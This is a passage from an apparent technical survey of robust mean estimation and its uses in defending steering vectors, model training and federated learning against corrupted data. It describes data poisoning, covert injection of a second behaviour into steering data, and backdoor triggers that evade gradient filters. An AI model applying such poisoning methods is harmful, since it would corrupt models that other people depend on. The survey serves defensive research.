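If the adversary is restricted enough, more data can make the error as small as desired, even when a constant fraction of the data stays corrupted. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) gives an estimator that achieves this in the noise-oblivious model, where the adversary chooses its corruptions without seeing the random noise in the samples. The method treats the true mean as the frequency of a single strong wave and the corruption as background interference, then uses a Fourier transform to find the frequency more and more precisely.

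Realizable contamination restricts the adversary to hiding data. For each possible value, the adversary picks a probability between 0 and ε, and a sample with that value goes missing with that probability. Patients who drop out of a drug trial because they tolerate the drug badly produce missing data of this kind. Earlier work showed that one can estimate the mean of a Gaussian to any accuracy in this model, even when ε is above one half.

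The reason lies in the tails. At x, a Gaussian with mean r is e^(rx − r²/2) times as dense as one with mean 0. By hiding points, the adversary can disguise a ratio of up to 1/(1 − ε), so it can make the two look alike out to a distance of about

B = log(1/(1 − ε)) / r.

Further out, the densities differ by more than the corruption can hide. Collecting enough points there takes a number of samples exponential in B², plus the usual number, roughly d/r².

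In high dimensions, an efficient SQ algorithm needs many more samples. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) proves that an SQ algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or use a number of samples that grows as d to the power of about B², ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. Halving the target error r therefore quadruples the exponent. This bound is also unconditional within the SQ model.

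Their algorithm nearly matches it. It computes moments up to an order of about B², finds the few directions in which some moment could be large, and searches exhaustively only in those directions. The search time does not depend on d but grows extremely fast with B. The algorithm also needs a rough starting estimate. When most of the data may be missing, it gets one by running a list-decodable estimator and comparing the candidates in a tournament, which can pick out a good one because this adversary cannot plant false clusters.

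## How well do the estimators work with few samples and on neural embeddings?

For Gaussian inliers, the guarantees require on the order of d/ε² samples, which is 50,000 points with 500 dimensions and 10% corruption. Researchers who average neural embeddings often have far fewer, perhaps a few hundred sentences with a 768-dimensional vector for each. On such data sets, the standard filter can do much worse than the plain average. One cause is that the filter's stopping threshold ignores the sample size, which is easy to correct. The other, harder problem is that nobody knows the covariance of embeddings in advance.

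### Early tests with plentiful data

In 2017, Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first experimental comparison of robust estimators they knew of. They used synthetic data with 100 to 400 dimensions and 10% corruption, and drew 10d/ε² samples, or 1,000 per dimension. Their benchmark was the average of the inliers alone. The filter's error was almost identical to the benchmark's at every dimension they tried. Lai and colleagues' estimator came second. The errors of the plain average, pruning and the geometric median all grew with the dimension.

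The filter in these tests had two practical adjustments. It measured deviations from the median along the top eigenvector, because outliers have already shifted the mean. It also searched for a cutoff that deleted between 0.5 and 1.5 times the expected number of outliers. This search greatly improved accuracy, but it requires a fair estimate of ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested on real data, using the genes of 1,387 Europeans. Earlier work had shown that plotting such data along the two directions of greatest variance produces a rough map of Europe. They added fake points to a 20-dimensional version of the data, which destroyed the map. Pruning did not restore it, but a filter for robust covariance estimation restored most of it. The filter also deleted some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The data set included only four people from Turkey, and a filter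 that relies on geometry alone cannot distinguish a rare group from contamination.

### Why the standard filter fails on small samples

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested about a dozen estimators on much smaller data sets. By default, they use 500 points in 500 dimensions, with 10% corruption and Gaussian inliers of variance 1. In a typical test, the outliers form a tight cluster about √d ≈ 22 units from the true mean, roughly as far away as the inliers are. The table gives the average error over five runs and the running time on a laptop.

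| Estimator | Error, 500 points | Error, 200 points | Seconds, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Filter, usual threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.5 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.2 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, usual threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.7 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.7 |
| Lai and colleagues' dimension halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
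| Cheng and colleagues' gradient descent | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues' method, usual threshold | 1.62 | 5.62 | 1,077 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues' method, corrected threshold | 1.17 | 1.67 | 1,183 |

With 500 points, 450 are inliers, and their average alone would be off by about √(500/450) = 1.05. With 200 points, the inlier average would be off by about 1.67. The corrected filter and corrected quantum entropy scoring are therefore about as accurate as knowing which points to discard and averaging the rest.

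The uncorrected versions fail because of their stopping test. In the code from the 2017 experiments, the filter stops once the top eigenvalue is below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), where ε is the user's expected corruption fraction. For ε = 0.1, this threshold is 1.69. But with as many points as dimensions (n = d), clean Gaussian data already have a top eigenvalue of about (1 + √(d/n))² = 4. Sampling noise alone therefore puts the eigenvalue above the threshold, and the filter keeps deleting points as if they were outliers.

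Each deletion makes the test harder to pass, since a smaller sample has a larger top eigenvalue. In 500 dimensions, that eigenvalue would be about 10 with 100 clean points left and about 65 with ten. Anderson and Phillips found that pruning continued until very few points remained. The errors in the table fit this, since an average of m clean points is off by about √(500/m), which is 13 for three points and 22 for one. Quantum entropy scoring failed in the same way because Anderson and Phillips used the filter's threshold for it, as Dong and colleagues had not given constants for their own.

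The 2017 experiments could not have revealed the problem because they used a thousand points per dimension, and at that ratio the top eigenvalue of clean data is only about 1.06. In 500 dimensions, the top eigenvalue drops below 1.69 at around 5,500 points. As Anderson and Phillips increased the sample size, the errors of both uncorrected methods dropped abruptly from very large to nearly optimal, with quantum entropy scoring improving first.

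The corrected threshold is

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)².

Without the last term, t/√n, the threshold is the top eigenvalue of typical clean data. The term adds a margin for random variation. Anderson and Phillips set t = 10, which puts the threshold at about 6.0 for 500 points in 500 dimensions. By their bound, clean Gaussian data exceed it at most about once in 90,000 data sets. The rest of each algorithm stays the same.

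A higher threshold lets more outliers through. By Baik and Silverstein's formula, a tenth of the points could lie about 6.5 units out in one direction without raising the top eigenvalue above 6.0. These outliers would shift the average by 0.65. Because this shift is nearly perpendicular to the sampling error, the total error would rise only from about 1.05 to about 1.2.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) gives another filter for data sets with no more points than dimensions. The filter replaces the d × d covariance matrix with the n × n matrix of inner products between points. Measured from the mean, two independent inliers are nearly perpendicular, so their inner product is small compared with their squared lengths. Outliers on the same side of the mean have large inner products with one another. The filter subtracts d from each diagonal entry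 to cancel the typical squared length, then lowers the weights of points with large entries in the top singular vector. Its stopping level also includes terms in d and √(nd) to allow for sampling noise, but the theory does not specify the constant.

The four methods that did well in the table, including the corrected filter and corrected quantum entropy scoring, also came close to the clean average against several other attacks. Anderson and Phillips tried outliers in two clusters, outliers ten to twenty times as far away as the inliers, and the mixture of obvious and subtle outliers from the 2017 experiments. None of the methods beat the plain average when the adversary only deleted inliers. Deleting the top 10% along one direction shifts the mean by about 0.2 and lowers the variance there, so a filter that looks for high variance doesn't detect the change. No estimator noticeably improved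 on the plain average on uncorrupted Gaussian data either.

### Median-of-means and the Lee–Valiant estimator

Median-of-means is one of two simpler estimators from work on heavy-tailed distributions, which produce occasional extreme values even when no data is corrupted. It divides the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the block averages. Anderson and Phillips used ten blocks.

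Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, start from a preliminary estimate of the mean, delete a chosen number of points furthest from it, and average the rest. They proved that this needs almost the smallest possible number of samples if the variance is spread over enough dimensions. Their theorem covers heavy-tailed data but not adversarial corruption. According to *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R*, even their related one-dimensional estimator lacked a proven guarantee against corruption, unlike median-of-means. Anderson and Phillips adapted the high-dimensional method by setting the number of deleted points to the number of outliers they expected.

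The Lee–Valiant estimator uses only distance, so it has the same weakness as pruning. When the inliers had variance 1 and the outliers were about as far from the mean as the inliers, it did no better than other simple methods, and at high corruption it appeared to do worse than the plain average. When the outliers were much further away, it nearly matched the average of the clean data.

Anderson and Phillips report that median-of-means had errors close to the clean average's, especially with more data. That is much better than one would predict, because random division puts about 10% outliers in each block. Every block average, and therefore their median, then shifts by about 2.2 in the same direction, however large the sample. The low errors could occur if the outliers sat next to one another in the data set and fell into the same one or two blocks, leaving the others clean. In that case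 the result would not carry over to shuffled data.

### Unknown covariance and inliers in several clusters

Both the usual threshold and the corrected one assume that inliers have variance 1 in every direction. For other data, Anderson and Phillips estimate the average variance per coordinate and divide every point by the square root of that average. This roughly satisfies the assumption if the inliers vary equally in all directions. The corrected estimators still worked when the standard deviation was 5 in every direction. They also worked when the variances declined evenly from 25 to 0.1, with the largest about twice the average, though the filter lost some accuracy.

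Rescaling does not help if a few directions hold much of the variance. For example, if 500 points in 500 dimensions have half of their total variance in ten directions, rescaling gives each of those ten a variance of 25 and the others about 0.5. The threshold is 6.0, so clean data fail the test in all ten directions, and the filter deletes the most extreme inliers in each.

Rescaling by the full covariance matrix Σ would avoid the problem, but estimating Σ robustly takes about d² samples, or 590,000 for 768-dimensional embeddings.

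Methods that minimise the top eigenvalue, such as Cheng and colleagues' gradient descent, do not need the overall scale because they do not compare the eigenvalue with a fixed threshold. They are still less accurate if the variance differs between directions. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that a wrong guess at the covariance adds a term of order √(ετ) to the error. The guessed variance minus the true variance can vary by direction, and τ is the gap between its largest and smallest values. If the guess is wrong by the same amount in every direction, τ is zero and so is the added term.

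Unequal variances can reduce the number of samples needed. In Oliveira and colleagues' bound, the sampling part of the error is about √(tr(Σ)/n), where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all coordinates and n is the number of samples. Coordinates that barely vary add almost nothing to this total, so an embedding with thousands of coordinates does not necessarily require thousands of samples.

Inliers in several clusters are an extreme case of unequal variance. Anderson and Phillips tested three equally large Gaussian clusters, centred at the points whose coordinates are all −1, all 0 and all 1. In 500 dimensions, neighbouring centres are 22 units apart, and the variance along the line through them is about 334. Rescaling reduces this to about 200, still far above all the thresholds. The outliers were centred further along the same line, where every coordinate equals 2.

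Deleting one of the outer inlier clusters would move the mean by about 11, whereas leaving in all the outliers at 10% corruption would move it by only 4.5. Anderson and Phillips suspect that some methods did delete a whole cluster, since the filter, gradient descent and dimension halving all became less accurate as corruption rose. Quantum entropy scoring had irregular patches of high error. Dimension halving was the most accurate up to about 20% corruption, perhaps because the three centres lie on a line.

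Other departures from a Gaussian distribution did less harm. On data with independent Laplace or Poisson coordinates, the best estimators performed as they had on Gaussian data. On data with very heavy tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), several of them beat the average of the inliers, which is a poor estimator for such distributions.

### Word, sentence and image embeddings

To test embeddings of words in context, Anderson and Phillips had ChatGPT-4o write 400 sentences about fields of land and 400 about fields of study. Four language models then converted each occurrence of "field" into a vector. The land embeddings were the inliers, the study embeddings were the outliers, and the target was the average of all 400 land embeddings. Anderson and Phillips ran similar tests with photographs of cats and dogs, and with pleasant and unpleasant words embedded using GloVe, an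 older system that gives each word one vector regardless of context.

| Inliers and outliers | Points | Dimensions | Filter, corrected threshold | Quantum entropy scoring with early halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Field" of land, "field" of study | 400 | 384 to 768 | Much worse than the plain average | Nearly matches the clean average |
| Cats, dogs | 1,000 | 512 to 2,048 | Much worse than the plain average | Nearly matches the clean average |
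| Pleasant words, unpleasant words | 100 | 50 to 300 | About the same as the plain average | Best in 200 and 300 dimensions, but short of the clean average |

Early halting stops pruning once an algorithm has deleted more than twice the expected fraction of outliers, regardless of the top eigenvalue. Without it, quantum entropy scoring was significantly worse than the plain average on the sentence embeddings, because it kept deleting inliers. In the Gaussian tests, the rule almost never took effect.

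The code for quantum entropy scoring deletes a share of the points equal to half the expected corruption fraction in each round. With 10% corruption, early halting stops it after about five rounds, when roughly a quarter of the data is gone, so more than half of the deleted points must be inliers. Losing these inliers does little harm if they are spread around the mean, and the estimate can be accurate as long as the outliers have scores near the top.

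The filter remained poor even with early halting. Anderson and Phillips also gave it the same pruning rule as quantum entropy scoring, so the two methods differed only in how they scored points. The filter still did worse than the plain average on corrupted sentence embeddings, except at high corruption, where their errors were similar. Anderson and Phillips conclude that the filter does poorly because it scores points only along the top eigenvector. That direction may reflect ordinary differences between sentences, such as their grammar, more than the difference between the two meanings of "field", while a score that covers many directions can pick up both.

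On the image embeddings, gradient descent and dimension halving had errors similar to the plain average's in most cases, and the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean were much worse. The Lee–Valiant estimator nearly matched quantum entropy scoring on three of the four language models, but not on images. Median-of-means beat the plain average on both sentences and images, but its results may also depend on how the data were ordered.

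Even with more data (5,000 images in 512 dimensions), only quantum entropy scoring and median-of-means consistently beat the plain average. The shape of the embeddings' distribution therefore seems to matter more here than the sample size.

For embeddings without planted outliers, the researchers measured how far each estimate was from held-out points. No method significantly beat the plain average. Quantum entropy scoring with early halting did about as well as the average, so using it on clean data loses little accuracy. The filter did significantly worse than the average on the sentence embeddings.

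In all the tests with planted outliers, the algorithms received the true corruption fraction, which a real user would have to guess. In simulations with 20% corruption, quantum entropy scoring with early halting lost accuracy when the guess was too low, but not when it was too high.

### Corrupted data for steering language models

Contrastive steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers collect prompts, each with one response that shows a behaviour and one that does not. They run both through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then compute a steering vector by subtracting the mean activation of the responses without the behaviour from the mean of those with it. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model generates text makes the behaviour more likely, and subtracting it makes it less likely.

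*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tests how much corrupted examples affect steering and whether robust estimators help. Cullen Anderson and Jeff Phillips, who ran the embedding tests, also worked on this study. It covers instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, and six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and resisting correction.

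Each data set has 1,000 pairs of responses, 800 for computing the steering vector and 200 for testing it. The main measure is the average difference between the model's raw scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that does not. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the pairs in three ways and repeated each experiment three times.

A simple calculation predicts much of what they found. Write s for the clean steering vector and ε for the fraction of corrupted pairs.

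- **Random text:** Strings of random characters replace some of the responses. They have similar activations whether they replace responses with or without the behaviour, so they mostly cancel in the subtraction and leave about (1 − ε)s.
- **Swapped labels:** The two responses in a pair trade places, so the pair contributes −s instead of s. The result is (1 − 2ε)s, which is 60% of the original length at 20% corruption and 20% of it at 40%.
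- **Another behaviour:** Pairs from a data set for a different behaviour, with steering vector s′, replace some of the originals. The result is (1 − ε)s + εs′, which can point in a new direction.

Random text and swapped labels both shortened the steering vector but barely changed its direction. Random text had little effect on the model's behaviour, but swapped labels weakened steering considerably once they exceeded about 20% of the data. Anderson and colleagues note that using a larger multiple of the vector would mostly repair the damage in both cases.

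Injecting another behaviour did the most harm, and the amount of harm depended on how the two behaviours were related. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction point in roughly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.67). If they had equal lengths, 20% corruption would turn the combined vector by about 13 degrees and leave it 67% as strong along s, and 40% corruption would turn it by about 42 degrees and leave it 33% as strong. The vectors for coordinating with other AIs and seeking power are similar (cosine similarity 0.80). By the same calculation, 20% corruption would turn the combined vector by 7 degrees and leave it 96% as strong.

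Steering usually tolerated 10–20% corruption fairly well, partly because the direction need not be exact. When the researchers planted artificial outliers to rotate the vector by a chosen angle, steering weakened gradually and often still worked after a moderate rotation. This tolerance may also make an attack hard to notice, since the vector can still steer the intended behaviour while promoting a second one. Corrupted vectors also had little effect on a 100-question test of general knowledge.

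In some experiments on the two larger models, corruption weakened the intended behaviour, as it had on Llama, but did not strengthen the injected one.

### Robust estimators on the steering data

Anderson and colleagues replaced both means with robust estimates. The most useful estimator was a version of Lee and Valiant's that gives distant points less weight. With random text as the corruption, it matched the clean steering vector's performance at corruption levels up to 30%. With swapped labels, it nearly matched that performance, except at 40% corruption. It also removed most of the effect of injecting a behaviour that pointed the opposite way, and had almost no effect on clean data.

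The estimator was unreliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When the researchers corrupted wealth-seeking data with power-seeking data, the estimator's vector was closer to the power-seeking direction than the plain averages were. They conclude that it misclassified inliers as outliers. A distance-based rule makes this error when the injected examples lie nearer the centre of the combined data than many of the inliers do. Across pairs of similar behaviours, the estimator usually still reduced the injected behaviour's influence, but it sometimes weakened the intended behaviour too.

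Median-of-means, coordinate-wise pruning and quantum entropy scoring consistently did worse than the Lee–Valiant estimator. Most of these alternatives gave almost the same results as the plain averages. This would be expected for median-of-means if the corrupted pairs were scattered through the data, since every block would then contain some of them. The researchers also tried subtracting the activations within each pair first and then taking a robust mean of the differences, but this typically removed less of the corruption's effect.

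### Why did quantum entropy scoring do well in one study and poorly in the other?

Quantum entropy scoring deletes points only while the top eigenvalue exceeds a threshold. On the sentence embeddings, the top eigenvalue stayed above the threshold, and only early halting ended the pruning. On the steering data, the method often found no outliers at all, which suggests that the top eigenvalue didn't exceed the threshold even before any deletions. If so, the method never used its scores to delete points in those cases.

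Anderson and colleagues attribute this to non-Gaussian inliers, probably made worse by having more dimensions than points. The corrected threshold does become more lenient as d/n grows. It is 8.3 for 400 points in 768 dimensions, as in the largest sentence embeddings, and 13.1 for 800 points in 4,096 dimensions, as in the larger models' activations. If the steering study used the same threshold and rescaling, and the inliers varied equally in all directions, a cluster containing 20% of the points could be about 6 units from the inliers without exceeding the threshold, while a typical inlier would be 64 units from the mean.

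Such a cluster would shift the mean by about 1.2, which is less than the sampling error of about 2.3 and would be a minor loss of accuracy on a Gaussian benchmark. The shift can still do more damage than the sampling error because it lies along a direction that affects behaviour. Sampling error is spread over thousands of directions, most of which probably have little to do with any particular behaviour.

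Sample size does not fully explain the results. Anderson and colleagues repeated some experiments with 8,068 training pairs, for which the threshold would be only 3.3. The results did not change meaningfully, and the Lee–Valiant estimator still removed only part of the corruption's effect.

The outliers may also have been harder to separate from the inliers. A trained network is likely to clearly distinguish cats from dogs, or the two meanings of "field", but the steering data sets all consist of two-answer questions about an AI's preferences, so examples of different behaviours may overlap.

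One could test these explanations by making quantum entropy scoring delete a fixed share of the steering data, regardless of the top eigenvalue, and counting how many of the deleted examples were corrupted. A better stopping rule might be enough if most were corrupted, but if most were inliers, the problem would be the scores themselves, and changing the threshold would not help.

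## How can filtering gradients protect the training of a model?

Gradient descent follows the average of the training examples' gradients, so an estimator that bounds the error of this average also limits the effect of corrupted examples on a single step. Some defences compute a robust average at every step. Sever uses less computation by training the model normally, filtering the examples by their gradients, and training again.

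### A robust mean at every step

*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, 2018) estimates the mean gradient with Lai and colleagues' dimension-halving method, then uses that estimate in an ordinary gradient descent step.

Each estimate is slightly wrong, so one might worry that the errors build up over thousands of steps. They do not if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Let the curvature lie between m and M, with m above zero, and let D be the distance from the current parameters to the best ones. With a step size η = 2/(m + M), a step along the exact gradient multiplies D by at most 1 − ηm. If the estimated gradient is off by at most αD + β, then

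new distance ≤ (1 − η(m − α)) · D + ηβ.

When α is below m, the distance to the best parameters shrinks until it is about β/(m − α). For example, with m = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, descent ends within about 0.2 of them, however many steps it takes. When α is above m, the bound no longer shrinks. In Prasad and colleagues' simulations, descent stayed at its starting point once the corruption was high enough.

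The αD term is there because gradients vary more when the model is further from the optimum. In linear regression, an example's gradient is proportional to its input vector times the prediction error. A poor model makes large errors, which spread out the inliers' gradients and make outliers harder to detect.

Prasad and colleagues tested linear regression with 10% corruption and 1,000 samples per dimension. Their estimate stayed about 0.1 from the true parameters as the dimension grew, while the errors of ordinary least squares and four robust alternatives increased. They also reconstructed photographs of faces covered by randomly placed blocks, treating each pixel as a data point. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, their average error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction.

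Their proof uses a fresh batch of data at every step, because the current parameters depend on any data that earlier steps used. They regard this as a theoretical convenience that isn't needed in practice. *Robust Gradient Descent for Phase Retrieval* (2024) also assumes fresh samples when it applies stability-based estimators to recover a signal from measurements whose signs are missing.

Computing time is a bigger practical obstacle. Ordinary training estimates each gradient from a small random batch. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, a robust estimate over the full data set needs 500 times as many gradients per step, and filtering them takes additional time.

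### Sever

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, avoid this cost by filtering only when training has nearly finished:

1. Train on the current data with any standard method until the average gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the top singular vector of the resulting n × d matrix, which is the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix.
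4. Score each example by its squared projection onto that vector. If the scores are too large on average, delete examples with a single random threshold, as in the randomised filter.
5. Return to step 1, and stop when step 4 deletes nothing.

To see why the gradients give the outliers away, write g_in and g_out for the average gradients of the inliers and the outliers. Training stops when the overall average is zero, so

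(1 − ε) g_in + ε g_out = 0.

Suppose the outliers have moved the model to poor parameters, where g_in has length 1 and the inliers alone would still move the parameters a long way. With 1% corruption, g_out must have length 99 and point the opposite way to cancel g_in. The gap of 100 between the two groups adds 99 to the variance of the gradients in that direction, which is easy to detect if the inliers' own variance is about 1.

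The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the inliers, which must hold at every parameter setting the training method is allowed to reach. Their gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and their average gradient is within σ√ε of the true one. With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns parameters where the true expected loss has a slope of at most

γ + O(σ√ε),

where γ is the slope at which the training method itself stops. The dimension does not appear in this bound. In each round, the filter either deletes examples, of which at least half are outliers on average, or leaves the data alone because the variance is low. In the latter case, the corrupted average gradient is close to the true one, so a point where one is nearly zero is a point where the other is too.

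Sever requires a single set of inliers that behaves well at every parameter setting. Robustly estimating the gradient at every step has a weaker requirement, because the well-behaved set can differ between settings. Diakonikolas and colleagues present a version of this approach in an appendix, but they prefer Sever because it usually needs only a few rounds of training and works with existing software for each learning problem.

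### Convex losses and deep networks

If the loss is convex, a small slope means the model is nearly as good as possible, because the loss can fall by at most the slope times the distance to the best parameters. In a region of radius r, the excess loss is therefore of order (σ√ε + γ)r. If the curvature is also at least m everywhere, a small slope means the parameters are close to the best ones, and the excess loss is of order (εσ² + γ²)/m. With σ = 1, 1% corruption and exact training, these bounds are 0.1r and 0.01/m, ignoring constants.

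The bounds for particular models are weaker. For support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, the excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.3 at 1% corruption. For linear regression, the proof requires about d⁵/ε² examples, which is 3 × 10¹⁵ for 500 dimensions and 10% corruption.

Sever's main theorem does not require convexity, so it covers neural networks. But a network's loss has many points with zero slope, some of which are poor models, and the theorem does not rule out outliers steering training towards one of these. The assumptions are also hard to meet. The general result needs at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of corrupted examples. For a network with a million parameters and 1% corruption, that is 100 million examples, while networks often have more parameters than training examples. Diakonikolas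 and colleagues tested Sever only on linear models.

### The regression and spam experiments

In the experiments, Sever ran for a few rounds and deleted a fixed share of the examples in each, starting with the highest-scoring. This replaces the variance threshold with a guess at ε. The rival methods deleted the same share but scored examples by the distance of their features from the mean, by their loss or by the length of their gradient. Another rival, RANSAC, fitted models to random subsets of the data.

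The regression task was to predict how strongly molecules act on a protein, with 3,084 training examples in 410 dimensions. The planted outliers cancelled the correlation between the features and the response, so a model fitted to all the data would predict zero for every molecule. For classification, a support vector machine learned to recognise spam from 4,137 emails, each with 5,116 features. Corruption here means the number of outliers divided by the number of clean examples.

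| Task | Corruption | Error on clean data | Rival methods | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein activity, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.51 to 2.33 | 1.42 |
| Spam, share misclassified | 1% | 3% | 13.4% to 20.5% | 7.3% |

On the regression data, most competing defences did worse than no defence because they mainly deleted inliers, which gave the outliers more influence. The spam figures are each method's worst result over a large set of attacks, and even with Sever, the error was more than twice that of a model trained on clean data.

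At 3% corruption, Sever's worst error on the spam data rose to 13.5%. Six of 48 attacks caused errors this serious because the model classified some outliers correctly. A support vector machine gives such examples a gradient of zero, so Sever scored them as harmless. After Sever deleted other outliers and retrained the model, the model misclassified the outliers it had missed, and their scores rose sharply. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% on all six attacks.

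### False updates in federated training

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. A server sends out the current parameters, each client computes a gradient on its own data, and the server averages the gradients and updates the parameters with the average. A faulty or malicious client, called Byzantine, can send any vector instead of its gradient. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) makes the typical assumption that Byzantine clients know the whole system and can collaborate.

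Spectral aggregation applies the filter to the clients' vectors in every round and averages what is left. Each data point is now one client's update, n is the number of clients, and ε is the share that are Byzantine. Byzantine clients have more freedom than someone who poisons a data set, because they do not need to find an example that produces the gradient they want.

Honest clients also disagree with one another. A client that averages B examples has some random noise in its gradient, with variance s²/B in a given direction if one example has variance s². The clients' data also differ, which adds a variance κ² that no batch size removes. By the usual rule for inliers of limited variance, the error of the robust average is of order

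√(ε(s²/B + κ²)).

With s² = 100, κ² = 1 and 10% Byzantine clients, raising B from 100 to 10,000 lowers this from 0.45 to 0.32, and raising B further hardly helps. As with the rare groups in the genetic data, the filter may also delete the updates of honest clients with unusual data, such as the few hospitals that treat a rare disease.

*Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) proves convergence under limits on both kinds of variance, with up to a quarter of the participants Byzantine and no assumption about how the clients' data arose. *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) extends the analysis to clients that take several steps on their own before reporting. This reduces communication but also lets honest clients' models drift apart.

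Another way to handle differences between clients' data is to let clients share only part of the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) analyses clients that share a representation while each keeps its own output layer. If the representation has p parameters and H honest clients have τ samples each, the paper's proof bounds one part of the sampling noise by a term of order √(p/(τH)). This term is the same for 100 honest clients with 1,000 samples each as for a single data set of 100,000 samples.

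### Aggregation in very large dimension

A network with a billion parameters has a covariance matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store. Some practical versions of the filter therefore split each update into chunks of 1,000 coordinates and filter each chunk separately. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) shows that this loses the filter's theoretical guarantee, because small errors in many chunks add up to a total error that grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters. A network with 262,000 parameters has 262 chunks, so the total error can be about √262 ≈ 16 times the error in one chunk.

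*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes RandEigen, a method that does not use chunks. RandEigen projects each update onto a number of random directions proportional to log d, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It then runs the randomised filter on the projected data, scoring updates by distance instead of squared distance. The filter stops when the top eigenvalue stabilises or when too few updates remain. Lee and colleagues describe RandEigen as the first method with a dimension-free error bound and a running time of about nd, although quantum entropy scoring had achieved both in 2019. RandEigen's more useful feature is that it needs no variance threshold, which a server would otherwise have to estimate from clean gradients.

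The main tests used 100 clients for image classifiers with about 262,000 parameters and 20 clients for BERT, a language model with about 130 million. The table shows results when 20% of the clients were malicious.

| Task and attack | Measure | Plain average | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, attack designed for chunked filters | Accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
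| Handwritten digits, older attack on accuracy | Accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Handwritten digits, chosen misclassifications | Attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Sentiment of text, attack designed for chunked filters | Accuracy | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
| Sentiment of text, backdoor | Attack success | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

RandEigen took two or three seconds per step on the image tasks, compared with 30 to 40 for the chunked filter. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. It kept working until about a third of the clients were malicious.

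The theory behind RandEigen is much weaker than these results. The proof covers corruption only up to 1/12 and bounds the error by √20(2/ε + 2) standard deviations. The bound grows as corruption falls, from about 116 at the maximum to about 900 at 1%. For the image classifiers at 1% corruption, simple coordinate-wise methods have a bound of order √(εd), or about 50. The strongest attack in the experiments exploits the fixed thresholds of older filters, so an attacker who designed updates against RandEigen's own stopping rule might do better.

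*SpectralKrum* (2025) also uses the history of training. Its server records recent averages and finds the few directions in which they mostly vary. These averages have already been through a robust filter, so they should be cleaner than the incoming updates. The server compares the new updates within the directions it found and favours those close to their neighbours. It also rejects updates with too much of their length outside those directions. This second test cannot catch a false update that stays within the usual directions, so catching one depends on the comparison with neighbours.

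### Why backdoors are different

Sever was built to defend against attacks that make a model worse on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor does not do. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried the defences based on robust optimization, including Sever and the method of Prasad and colleagues, on backdoored image data. They report in passing that these defences could not reliably detect the poisoned examples.

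A likely reason follows from the equation for a trained model. If poisoned examples ruin the model for clean inputs, g_in is large and g_out must be far larger. But a network with a backdoor can learn both the correct label for clean images and the attacker's label for images with the trigger. In one example from Tran and colleagues, a network trained with 250 poisoned images was 92–93% accurate on clean test images, the same as an unpoisoned network, and gave the attacker's label to nearly 90% of images with the trigger. Once a network fits both groups, g_in and g_out are both close to zero. The poisoned examples then resemble the correctly classified outliers in the spam data, except that retraining may not expose them.

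Sever's guarantee can hold in full for such a backdoored network. The guarantee is a small slope in the expected loss on clean data, which the network has. Inputs with the trigger are practically absent from the clean distribution, so the guarantee does not cover the network's behaviour on them.

Lee and colleagues may have succeeded against backdoors despite this because, in their federated tests, the attackers sent their updates directly, and many of these were much larger than the honest ones. RandEigen also filters at every step, including early ones, when the network has not yet learned the trigger and the poisoned examples still have large gradients. Early filtering may also explain why it worked against two attacks that poison an ordinary training set to cause chosen misclassifications. It cut their success rates from 87% and 93% to below 5%, and the poisoned gradients already stood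 out at the first training step.

Lee and colleagues warn that an attack might succeed without shifting any single training step much, in which case bounding the error of each average gradient would not stop it. Tran and colleagues instead looked for poisoned examples in the network's learned representations, because a network that responds to a trigger must represent it somewhere.

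## How do spectral signatures find backdoor examples?

Tran and colleagues published the spectral signatures defence in 2018. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, letting the attack succeed, and uses that network's representations to find the poisoned examples. The defender then deletes those examples and trains a second network on the remaining data.

### The algorithm

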